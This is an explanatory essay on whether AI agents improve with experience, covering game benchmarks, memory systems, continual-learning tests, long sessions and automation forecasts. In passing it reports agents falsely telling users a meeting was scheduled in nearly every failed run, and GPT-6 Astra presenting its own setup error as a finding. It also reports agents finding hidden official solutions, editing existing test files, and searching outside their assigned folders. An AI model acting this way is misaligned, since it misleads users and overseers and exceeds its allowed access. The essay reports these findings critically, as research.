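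New models can get much better at a game without learning any faster from playing it. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely win this card-based computer game a few months earlier, but the newest ones win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

If a new model performs better from the start but doesn't improve with practice, an employer gets the whole benefit on the first day and nothing more until the next release. If it improves quickly with practice, early results will understate how well the agent can do, and an employer who tries it on only one or two tasks may reject it too soon.

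### How much experience an agent needs

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, measures how much practice a player needs by counting actions. The games come without instructions or stated goals. An agent sees only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than a human beginner typically needs.

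The best model score on ARC-AGI-3 rose only from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning the model may do before it acts.

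| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well even at the lowest effort level when it had access to its earlier reasoning, but much worse at every level when it had only its notes. Much of what it had worked out about a game was evidently missing from the notes, or was in a form it couldn't use as well, even though the notes were unusually precise. Astra had invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the remaining steps.

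In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding people who failed a level makes the baseline more demanding. But ARC Prize paid participants for their time and for each game they completed, so they had no financial reason to use few actions.

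Counting actions measures how much experience an agent has had, but not how much computing it does between actions, which can be a great deal. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $19,000. A company may accept expensive computing if each trial uses up materials or annoys a customer, but not if it could run a thousand cheap trials instead.

ARC Prize also noticed that models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. This resembles Rickard's experiment with letters and numbers, in which people switched abruptly from counting to remembering.

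An agent whose harness can run code can also keep what it learns by writing it into programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat when guards appeared, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues built a harness based on this idea, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests them. Using this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games.

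That score is somewhat generous, because the researchers ran Opus 4.8 first, then ran Fable 5 on any game where Opus scored below 80%, and kept the better result. Still, Opus 4.8 could evidently discover the rules of a game when the harness made it test its ideas, even though it was one of the models that showed no improvement at Earthborne Rangers. In Earthborne Rangers, players have the rules from the start and need good strategy instead. Epoch AI also informally tried code, Claude Code and Codex on that game and saw no significant improvement.

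### From games to jobs

Epoch AI argues that learning an obscure game is a reasonable stand-in for learning a job, since both involve working something out from scratch. Games also meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expertise unusually well, because their rules stay the same and feedback is quick and clear. An agent that can't improve at a game is therefore unlikely to improve on its own at work with vague goals and delayed results, though improving at a game doesn't show that it could improve at such work.

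ARC Prize acknowledges that this limit applies to its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals and always respond to an action in the same way. The games don't test some things a new employee may have to do, such as learning which of two managers to believe or discovering months later that a popular decision was a mistake.

In other respects, the games may make agents look worse than they would at work. Researchers choose obscure games so that models can't use what they already know, while an employer wants them to use it. Colleagues can also correct an agent, and an employer can choose the harness that suits it best. A software agent that starts with good general knowledge may need to learn only the customs of one company.

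In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2, one of the three models that improved most clearly with practice at Earthborne Rangers. An agent that falls short of that standard on a first assignment can still get closer with feedback, as many new employees do.

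## Memory carried from one task to the next

Tasks on the job rarely repeat as exactly as games do, so an agent has to apply what it learned from one task to different ones. An agent with fixed weights can carry those lessons forward only as text and files.

### Recording, distilling, retrieving and acting

*CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that carried memory from one task to the next. It performed tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world and kept lessons from each attempt. The lessons raised its score on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points, with no change to the model.

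Most later designs have the same four stages. First the harness records the run, including the agent's actions and their results. A model then distils the record into something shorter, such as a written lesson or a script that later runs can reuse (often called a skill). When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves the stored items that seem most relevant. Finally the agent reads them along with the task and acts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, express the last two stages in a formula that simplifies to

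*y* = *π*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

where *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is what the harness retrieves for it, *π* is the model and *y* is what the agent does. (This Zhao is not the author of the study of hazards within tasks.) Experience changes only *M*, so the agent can improve only if the right item is in memory, reaches the context window and affects what the agent does.

Memory can go wrong as early as the recording stage, because a record of success doesn't show how the agent succeeded. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had to discard a trial because they had set up a software test incorrectly. Agents with memory found the official solutions in the project's hidden history, remembered where to look, and were succeeding every time by the third task. Agents that started each task afresh never found the solutions.

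Distilling can lose important details. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that systems that merge and rewrite memories often make it unclear where a fact came from, so an agent might treat a customer's guess as something it had checked. Constant revision is also risky, as the title of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) suggests. A new lesson can also undo an old one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that successive rounds of automatic improvement built on each other only when each round included a safeguard against making earlier results worse.

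Scripts can carry a mistake unchanged from one task to the next. One of Froger and colleagues' agents wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and it reused the script in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this and 86.7% with scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

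An agent can retrieve a good lesson for the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with 12 rounds of code repair, keeping the stored skills the same and varying only which kinds of task could retrieve them. That difference alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of task improved or reduced overall performance.

### Updating the weights after deployment

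A developer could instead keep training the model on what happens at work, so that it would no longer need to find the right note. But this is still unusual. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, language models are "deployed as mostly static artifacts". In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose selling continual learning as a service for agents already in use, which suggests that most companies don't yet have it.

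Tests of learning across tasks show the same pattern. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) allows any method of learning, including changes to the model's weights, but the paper reports tests only of agents that keep their experience as text. In late November, all 12 systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard still did the same.

### How much experience helps

To measure learning across tasks, researchers need tasks that share something an agent couldn't have known in advance. Continual Learning Bench has 301 such tasks in six series. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and odd conventions, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database's owner reorganises it, so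 some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. In other series, the agent fixes faults in one codebase, forecasts furniture sales or plays poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

Asawa and colleagues run each agent twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time. They then calculate

gain = (*R*with − *R*without) / (*R*max − *R*without)

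where *R*with and *R*without are the average scores with and without experience, and *R*max is the highest possible score. If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, on a scale that ends at 1, its gain is 25%. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement that was possible. Because both scores come from the same tasks, an easy task late in the series can't pass for learning.

The simplest form of memory is to keep the whole history in the context window. The researchers compared this with a notepad that the model edits itself, Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE, which updates a playbook after every task. Snorkel AI has since revised some of the results on its *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard page.

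| Model and memory | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
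| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE, but Mem0 did at least as well as the whole history with GPT-5.4, and most systems have margins of error of about three to nine points. The leaderboard has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how much the best current agents gain.

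A positive gain shows that experience helps, but not that errors keep falling. In sales forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history improved by the third task and then stayed at about that level. Much of its gain in the database series arose because it often scored zero when it started afresh. It gained almost nothing from experience in poker, the codebase or a series about clinical studies. Its lead grew steadily only in a series about mapping radio channels, as it remembered transmitters that had gone silent.

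When conditions changed, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying knowledge into the first new task, while agents with their whole history adapted faster once they had feedback. Experience gave almost no advantage on that first task to ACE or to GPT-5.4 with its whole history. Agents often kept a mistaken early belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Nobody has yet published human scores on these tasks, though Snorkel AI is helping to collect some. We therefore can't say how a 25% gain compares with a new employee's.

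The benefit depends heavily on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of coding, research and reasoning tasks. Some series were designed so that agents could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks, while ordinary series had no guarantee that earlier work would be useful. In the designed series, some memory designs clearly helped agents learn more than others. In the ordinary series, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. An employer whose tasks have little in common should therefore expect smaller gains than those on Continual Learning Bench, whose designers made sure there was something to learn.

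Other tests show more benefit from memory, but they don't favour any one design. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every form of memory did better than none in the same harness. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five connected assignments, based on 89 professional roles. The best system completed 47.67% of the assignments. Detailed feedback and a second submission raised completion by a median of only 5.3 points.

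### Whether agents use the lessons they store

To test whether agents that do better with a memory system actually use the memories, Zhao and colleagues damaged the memories. They did this across four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including web shopping, household chores and mathematics. They treated full records of earlier runs separately from short distilled lessons.

When the researchers emptied the full records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks, success usually fell sharply. Success hardly changed when they did the same to the distilled lessons or scrambled the lessons' key details. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons than smaller ones.

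Agents using ReasoningBank, a system that stores only distilled lessons, did worse at web tasks when the lessons were removed, but not when every lesson was replaced with meaningless symbols. The agents evidently benefited from having something in that part of the prompt, but not from its content. Comparing the system only with an agent without memory would have made it look as if the agent had learned from experience. A fair test of memory needs a placebo, such as meaningless notes in the same format.

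Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons. Many lessons were too vague to help, the models paid most attention to the latest steps of the current run, and on factual questions they often knew the answer already. The lessons could also do harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed some shopping tasks without lessons but failed them with lessons. In 45% of these cases, it failed because a lesson distracted it from what the user wanted. In another 32%, it relied on an assumption that didn't fit the current page.

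Despite these findings, notes may still help when they contain something a model can't guess, such as the name of a particular database column. A general reminder to search carefully adds little to what the model already does. Timing may matter too, and Zhao and colleagues recommend supplying experience when an agent needs it instead of always putting it at the start.

*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent learn a lesson and test it in the same run. One model does the work while another supervises it and can redirect or stop it. The supervisor also turns useful procedures and failures into stored skills during the run. The system raised success rates by 14.6 percentage points with GLM-5.1 and 12.4 points with Kimi K2.6, while the amount of text the agents wrote fell by 43% and 47%, respectively. Because the system both supervises the work and stores lessons, these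 results don't show how much of the improvement came from memory.

### Sessions that never reset

Many people use agents without a memory system, giving them one task after another in the same session. Froger and colleagues studied this using ordinary tests in which each task normally starts afresh. They gave agents up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software faults in a row and let them keep their conversation and their own files. For the software tasks, the researchers restored the project to the correct starting version each time so that a bad repair in one task couldn't affect a later one.

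On average, none of the three models did clearly better at fixing faults in a continuing session than with fresh starts, although a programmer might be expected to fix the fortieth fault in a project more reliably than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their usual success rates, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell by 5.9 points.

However, all three did much less work per task, writing 20% to 60% less text. In the software tasks, they opened 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner. Human learning curves often measure time or labour per unit, and by that standard these agents did improve with experience. But they also had to read a longer history at each step, so total computation may not have fallen as much. The reduction in work appeared as early as the second personal-assistant task, too soon for a gradual learning curve.

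Skipping familiar files did little harm to the average accuracy of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro reduced its effort the most and began to make broad, careless changes. It edited existing test files 542 times in continuing sessions, compared with 56 times when it started fresh.

The averages also hide a loss of consistency. GPT-5.4 could still do most of the same software tasks, and its average success on them fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

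When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that agents kept more of their history, success on the software tasks fell below the fresh-start level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Keeping the whole history worked well in Continual Learning Bench, but the tasks there shared hidden facts that the agent needed. The software tasks were all solvable without any history, and the agents had up to 900,000 tokens of it to read.

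### Less checking over twenty tasks

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 106 agents, built on nine models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each. They borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers follow a group of people for years and record their habits and illnesses. Each agent had a notebook that carried its notes from one task to the next. Nobody told the agents to check the data before choosing how to analyse it, so the study could show whether they did so by habit.

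| | First ten tasks | Last ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing answers | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks on which the agent checked the data | 83% | 68% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of agents' error rate per task over a series of different tasks, and the rate stayed nearly flat. The small decline is statistically significant, but every agent did the same tasks in the same order. If the later tasks were slightly easier, errors would have fallen without any learning. If they were harder, the agents may have learned more than the decline indicates. Giving each agent a different order would have separated learning from task difficulty, and a group of agents without notebooks would have shown whether the notes made any difference.

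The same doubt applies to the fall in checking, since some tasks may have needed less of it. But the decline is much larger, and it resembles the reduced exploration that Froger and colleagues found when comparing identical tasks. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were also less likely to get the next one wrong. Assuming the checking caused this difference, Jiang and Colditz estimate that agents would have made about 7% fewer errors if they had all checked as often as the most careful quarter did.

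In a second group of 200 agents, the researchers looked for a different kind of misbehaviour, such as searching parts of the computer outside the assigned folder. Agents misbehaved in this way in 17% to 19% of cases throughout a series of 18 tasks, so experience alone did not make them stop.

### When a familiar tool changes

Skipping a check saves time as long as nothing has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software does change. They built a simple calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, priority 1 was the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. Agents in one group did two similar tasks on the same version, those in a second group switched versions between the tasks, and those in a third did only the final task.

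Nothing announced the change, and the service accepted outdated requests without an error message. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, the results were:

| Agent's experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% |
| From the other version | 23% |

Agents without experience had to guess, and their usual assumption was often right. Experienced agents had been told the rule by the user on their first task, and after the change they all began by applying the old rule.

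Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100%, depending on the kind of change. Agents with any experience, valid or not, looked at the documentation first in at most 6% of runs. One explained, "I already know the format from the previous search".

Agents sometimes followed an old rule even when the documentation gave the new one. In one example, a calendar tool had renamed its field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent with old experience still wrote "attendees", although the tool's description listed the new name. The calendar saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting. Agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs of this kind when the documentation was complete, and in 92% when it was incomplete.

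Memory can still be worth having when tools change. Suppose a share *q* of tasks comes just after a change like these. With incomplete documentation, an agent with memory succeeds on average (100 − 77*q*)% of the time, which is better than 63% as long as *q* is below about 48%. With complete documentation, experience adds much less, and the limit on *q* is about 24% even in the most favourable of the results above. Few tools change that often, but a company that judges an agent in a stable month would see the benefit of memory and miss the failures that follow a change.

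More experience made the agents less likely to succeed on the changed version. In a set of conditions with complete documentation, 46% succeeded after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. After ten tasks, none of the agents consulted the documentation first.

Xu and colleagues also stored the experience outside the conversation, as notes, retrieved memories or reusable scripts. Outdated experience then reduced success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience. The loss was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that full records influence agents more than summaries do. The notes still affected the agents, probably because many contained exact field names or values instead of general advice.

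The experiment was limited to small, artificial services and six models, which did not include the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers also did not preregister the tests with incomplete documentation. The models differed greatly. Qwen3.8-Flash, for example, looked at the saved result after every change and nearly always corrected its mistakes.

People can also be slow to give up a method that used to work. Xu and colleagues mention the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins described in 1942. People who had solved several problems one way kept using that method when a simpler one was available. The old method still worked, so they lost time but still solved the problems. The surgeons who moved from open to laparoscopic operations are a closer parallel, since their experience with the old technique was associated with worse results in the new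 one. But they knew that the technique had changed. No study has yet given people and agents the same unannounced change, so we don't know which would notice it sooner.

### Getting experienced agents to check

Telling agents to be careful was less effective than one might hope. Xu and colleagues tried several additions for agents with outdated experience:

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
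|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has been updated | 50% | not reported |
| General instruction to read the documentation | 29% | not reported |
| Same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

The general instruction failed because agents followed it on the first task but almost never on the second. Placing it next to the request worked, but only if the documentation contained the answer. Checking the saved result helped in both cases, though it more than doubled the number of model calls.

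Developers can also train agents for long sessions before releasing them. Froger and colleagues did this with Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model from Meta. They had it continue from a long existing session with six more tasks, instead of giving it each task separately. They rewarded it mainly for its result on each task and partly for its results on the tasks that followed, so that leaving behind a faulty script would lower its reward.

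| Training | Software tasks solved, fresh starts | Software tasks solved, continuing session |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The extra training used only personal-assistant tasks, so the model had learned something general about working with a long history. Most of the improvement came from having that history. Practising on six tasks in a row added only 0.7 points, but it led the agent to write 21% to 41% less than the version trained on separate tasks with a long history. In continuing sessions, the fully trained agent used an average of 2.7 steps per software task to test its work, compared with about 1.1 for the original model.

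## What the error trend means for forecasts of automation

METR's newest time horizons reach about a working week. A forecaster who uses them to predict when AI will take over a job has to extend them to projects that last months, adjust them from a 50% chance of success to the reliability an employer needs, and decide whether an agent will do the job better after a year than on its first day. These steps require assumptions about how errors change with task length or experience.

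### From a week's work to three months'

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person one week. For any value of *κ*, Hamilton's curve gives the agent's success rate on longer projects and the horizon it would need to complete 90% of week-long tasks. The last column assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate The Information reported.

| *κ* | Success on 1-week tasks | 4-week tasks | 13-week tasks | 50% horizon needed for 90% success on 1-week tasks | Wait until then |
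|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 0.01% | 7 weeks | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 23 weeks | 16 months |
| 0.37 | 50% | 31% | 17% | 163 weeks | 26 months |

A low *κ* therefore means that three-month projects will be automated sooner if failures can be discarded, but later if the work has to be right every time. A payroll office might want 99% reliability, which would take 22 months, 37 months or five years on the same assumptions, though nobody knows the shape of the curve at that level of reliability.

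These percentages also depend on the mix of tasks. Zhao showed that a low *κ* can come entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks, so an employer whose long projects are similarly hard may see success fall much faster. If the hazard within those projects doubled with each doubling of time (*k* = 2), the same agent would complete about one in 65,000 four-week projects.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has struggled with these conversions. It used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, lowered the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If horizons double every four months or so, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by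 about half a year. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for other methods. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

### What repeated attempts cost

An employer can make up for low reliability by having the agent try again. In the earlier example, workers with a one-hour horizon succeeded on 0.4%, 9% or 22% of eight-hour tasks, depending on *κ*, so they would need an average of 256, 11 or 4.5 attempts per success.

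*The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, converts such figures into dollar costs. Its defaults are $0.22 per agent step, 80 steps per hour of human work, and $150 per hour of a skilled person's time. With these defaults, one attempt by an agent at an eight-hour task costs about $141, while paying a person to do the task costs $1,200.

| *κ* | Attempts per success | Agent's cost per success | Compared with a person |
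|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | $36,000 | 30 times as much |
| 0.6 | 11 | $1,600 | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.37 | 4.5 | $630 | About half as much |

An agent that fails 78% of the time can therefore still be cheaper than a person, as long as someone can tell which attempts succeeded. That is easy if a program can test the result. If a person has to spend half an hour checking each attempt, the cost in the middle row rises to $2,400. People's attention is also already scarce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a human.

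Eleven attempts per success also doesn't mean that an agent will complete any given task if it tries 11 times. The figure is an average over many tasks. Suppose an employer gives an agent 100 tasks near its horizon and has it retry every failure. Like GPT-5 in METR's tests, it always solves about a third of them and never solves another third, and it solves the rest half the time:

| Round | Attempts | New successes | Attempts per new success |
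|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | 10 |

However many times the agent retries the failed tasks, about a third remain undone. If the success rate had been 50% on every task, each success would have taken two attempts on average, and the employer could have finished nearly all the tasks. So the differences in difficulty between tasks, which made it doubtful that an agent's error rate falls during a task, also limit what repeated attempts can achieve.

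Cheaper computing extends the length of tasks worth automating more when *κ* is low. At the calculator's prices, an employer can afford about 8.5 attempts per success before a person becomes cheaper. An agent reaches that limit on tasks 3.1 times as long as its horizon if *κ* is 1, and 6.6 times as long if *κ* is 0.6. If computing became ten times cheaper, those limits would rise to 6.4 and 22 times the horizon. Forecasts that assume rapidly falling prices therefore differ quite a lot between curves that are hard to distinguish using METR's data.

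Splitting the work makes the trend matter less. If someone can verify the result after every hour, an agent with a one-hour horizon needs about two attempts at each part, or 16 one-hour attempts for the day's work. At the calculator's prices, this costs about $280, whatever *κ* is. The calculation assumes that each part is no harder than a separate one-hour task, but many projects can't be split that way.

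### A new hire and a succession of models

Retries rely on the ability the agent already has, not on improvement with experience. Over a longer period, an employer may be choosing between a person who improves with experience and an agent that doesn't, but whose developer regularly releases better versions.

Suppose a new hire gets 20% of tasks wrong in the first month, and this rate falls by a fifth each time the number of months worked doubles. An agent starts at 18% and learns nothing on the job, but every six months a new version makes a third fewer errors. All of its mistakes are general ones, such as faulty reasoning or careless coding. The last column shows another agent that also starts at 18%, but 8 of those percentage points come from not knowing how this company works. New versions reduce only the other 10 points.

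| Month | New hire | Agent with general errors only | Agent that also lacks local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 7 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| 13 | 8.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| 25 | 7.1% | 3.6% | 10.0% |

The new hire overtakes both agents in the second month. The agent with only general errors retakes the lead after a year, although no version of it improved on the job. For this agent, replacing the model with a newer one is a good substitute for learning. Its errors halve about every ten months, so if learning on the job halved them once more, this job would be automated about ten months sooner.

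Without local knowledge, the agent's error rate can't get below 8% however good the model becomes, and the new hire's error rate falls below that level in month 18. If the agent's harness kept enough notes in the first year to halve the local errors, and each new version could read them, the agent's error rate in month 13 would be 8.4%, slightly lower than the new hire's. Whether automation happens at all in this case depends on the agent's ability to learn, unless someone at the company writes the local knowledge down.

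The example partly favors the new hire because it assumes that the person stays. A replacement would start again at 20%, while a new version of the agent can use the previous version's files. But an upgrade can also disrupt a setup that works, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next, as Epoch AI found with its board game.

Local knowledge is also hard to separate from general ability in practice. A better model may work out a company's customs from a few examples that an older one couldn't interpret. The 8 points would then shrink with each release, even if the agent had no new information.

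### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

To test how far current models are from doing its staff's work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

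The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

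Some of the failures look like a lack of local knowledge. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while one of the organisation's designers made a clean, simple one. The model had the information but didn't understand which features of the examples mattered. A new designer might make the same mistake once, then improve after a colleague's comments. The test allowed no comments, so it can't show whether the model would have improved too.

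Other failures had little to do with inexperience at Epoch AI. In a trial experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Any careful researcher, even one new to Epoch AI, would have suspected the setup. A better model could avoid this kind of error without learning on the job.

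Epoch AI already partly automates one kind of work from the test, simple charting. Hong and colleagues removed the charting exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. But newer models still fell short in Hong's November follow-up, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

These results are good evidence of how an agent performs when it is new to one small research organisation. They don't show how it would perform after six months of corrections, which the designer in the comparison had presumably received. An employer would learn much more about which to keep by giving a new model and a new recruit the same tasks and feedback for several months.

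### Does automation have to wait for learning on the job?

The best-known argument that AI's inability to learn on the job limits automation is in Patel's June 2025 essay about his trouble with transcripts and clips. He predicted that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more training data. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next. He argued that no instructions would be good enough for a pupil to play well at the first attempt.

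Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands what the client and audience like. He also expected the value of AI to jump once this happened, since many copies of a model could work in different jobs and combine what they learned.

In December, Patel (2025) used the argument to criticize laboratories for spending heavily to teach models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this spending was a waste if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, and that general human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a copy of the same essay, adds that people underestimate how many skills are specific to a company or situation. The last column of the new-hire example shows an agent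 that lacks such skills, and its local errors persist through every new release.

Two replies to the June essay disputed how much this would delay automation. Kokotajlo agreed that models lacked the ability, but gave even odds that they would have it by the end of 2028. He thought AI that could write code better than any person would speed up AI research enough to produce flexible learning within about a year.

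Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. Agents at the time couldn't match a software engineer given three hours, and they failed because they were confused or bad at working independently. He saw the gap in learning between models and people as a matter of degree. Models judged their own work less reliably and needed more examples to learn the same thing, but they were improving at both. He expected AI research to become fully automated before models matched the best people at learning on the job.

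Patel has since come to agree with much of this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The reasons include how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

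In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still held the premise of his earlier essays. He wrote that the learning abilities models lack make them less productive, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now thinks AI can automate research first, and that faster research will then produce models with the missing abilities.

The AI Futures Project made its large revision three days before Patel's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

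METR's report was their most important evidence. They calculated that it implies AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their methods extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgement, the speed-up reported by AI companies' staff and the share of research work that AI does. The post's summary makes no assumption about whether agents will first have to learn on the job. Their definition also leaves this open, since an AI that could replace a whole research staff would meet it however it gained that ability.

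Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the post, was more explicit in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil. He expects limitations such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. The resulting systems would learn quickly from all kinds of experience.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an interview with Patel the year before, Erdil expected that automating everything people can do remotely would take about 30 years, so this forecast has become shorter too, although the two forecasts may define full automation differently. Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether AI can keep accelerating AI research with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and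 Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil gave this disagreement as the reason for forecasting a later date than Kokotajlo, rather than any claim about how well agents learn at work.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | No obvious way to add it to current models |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI will automate AI research, which will supply the missing abilities |
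| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can probably replace human AI researchers in 2027 | AI is already speeding up research much more than they expected |
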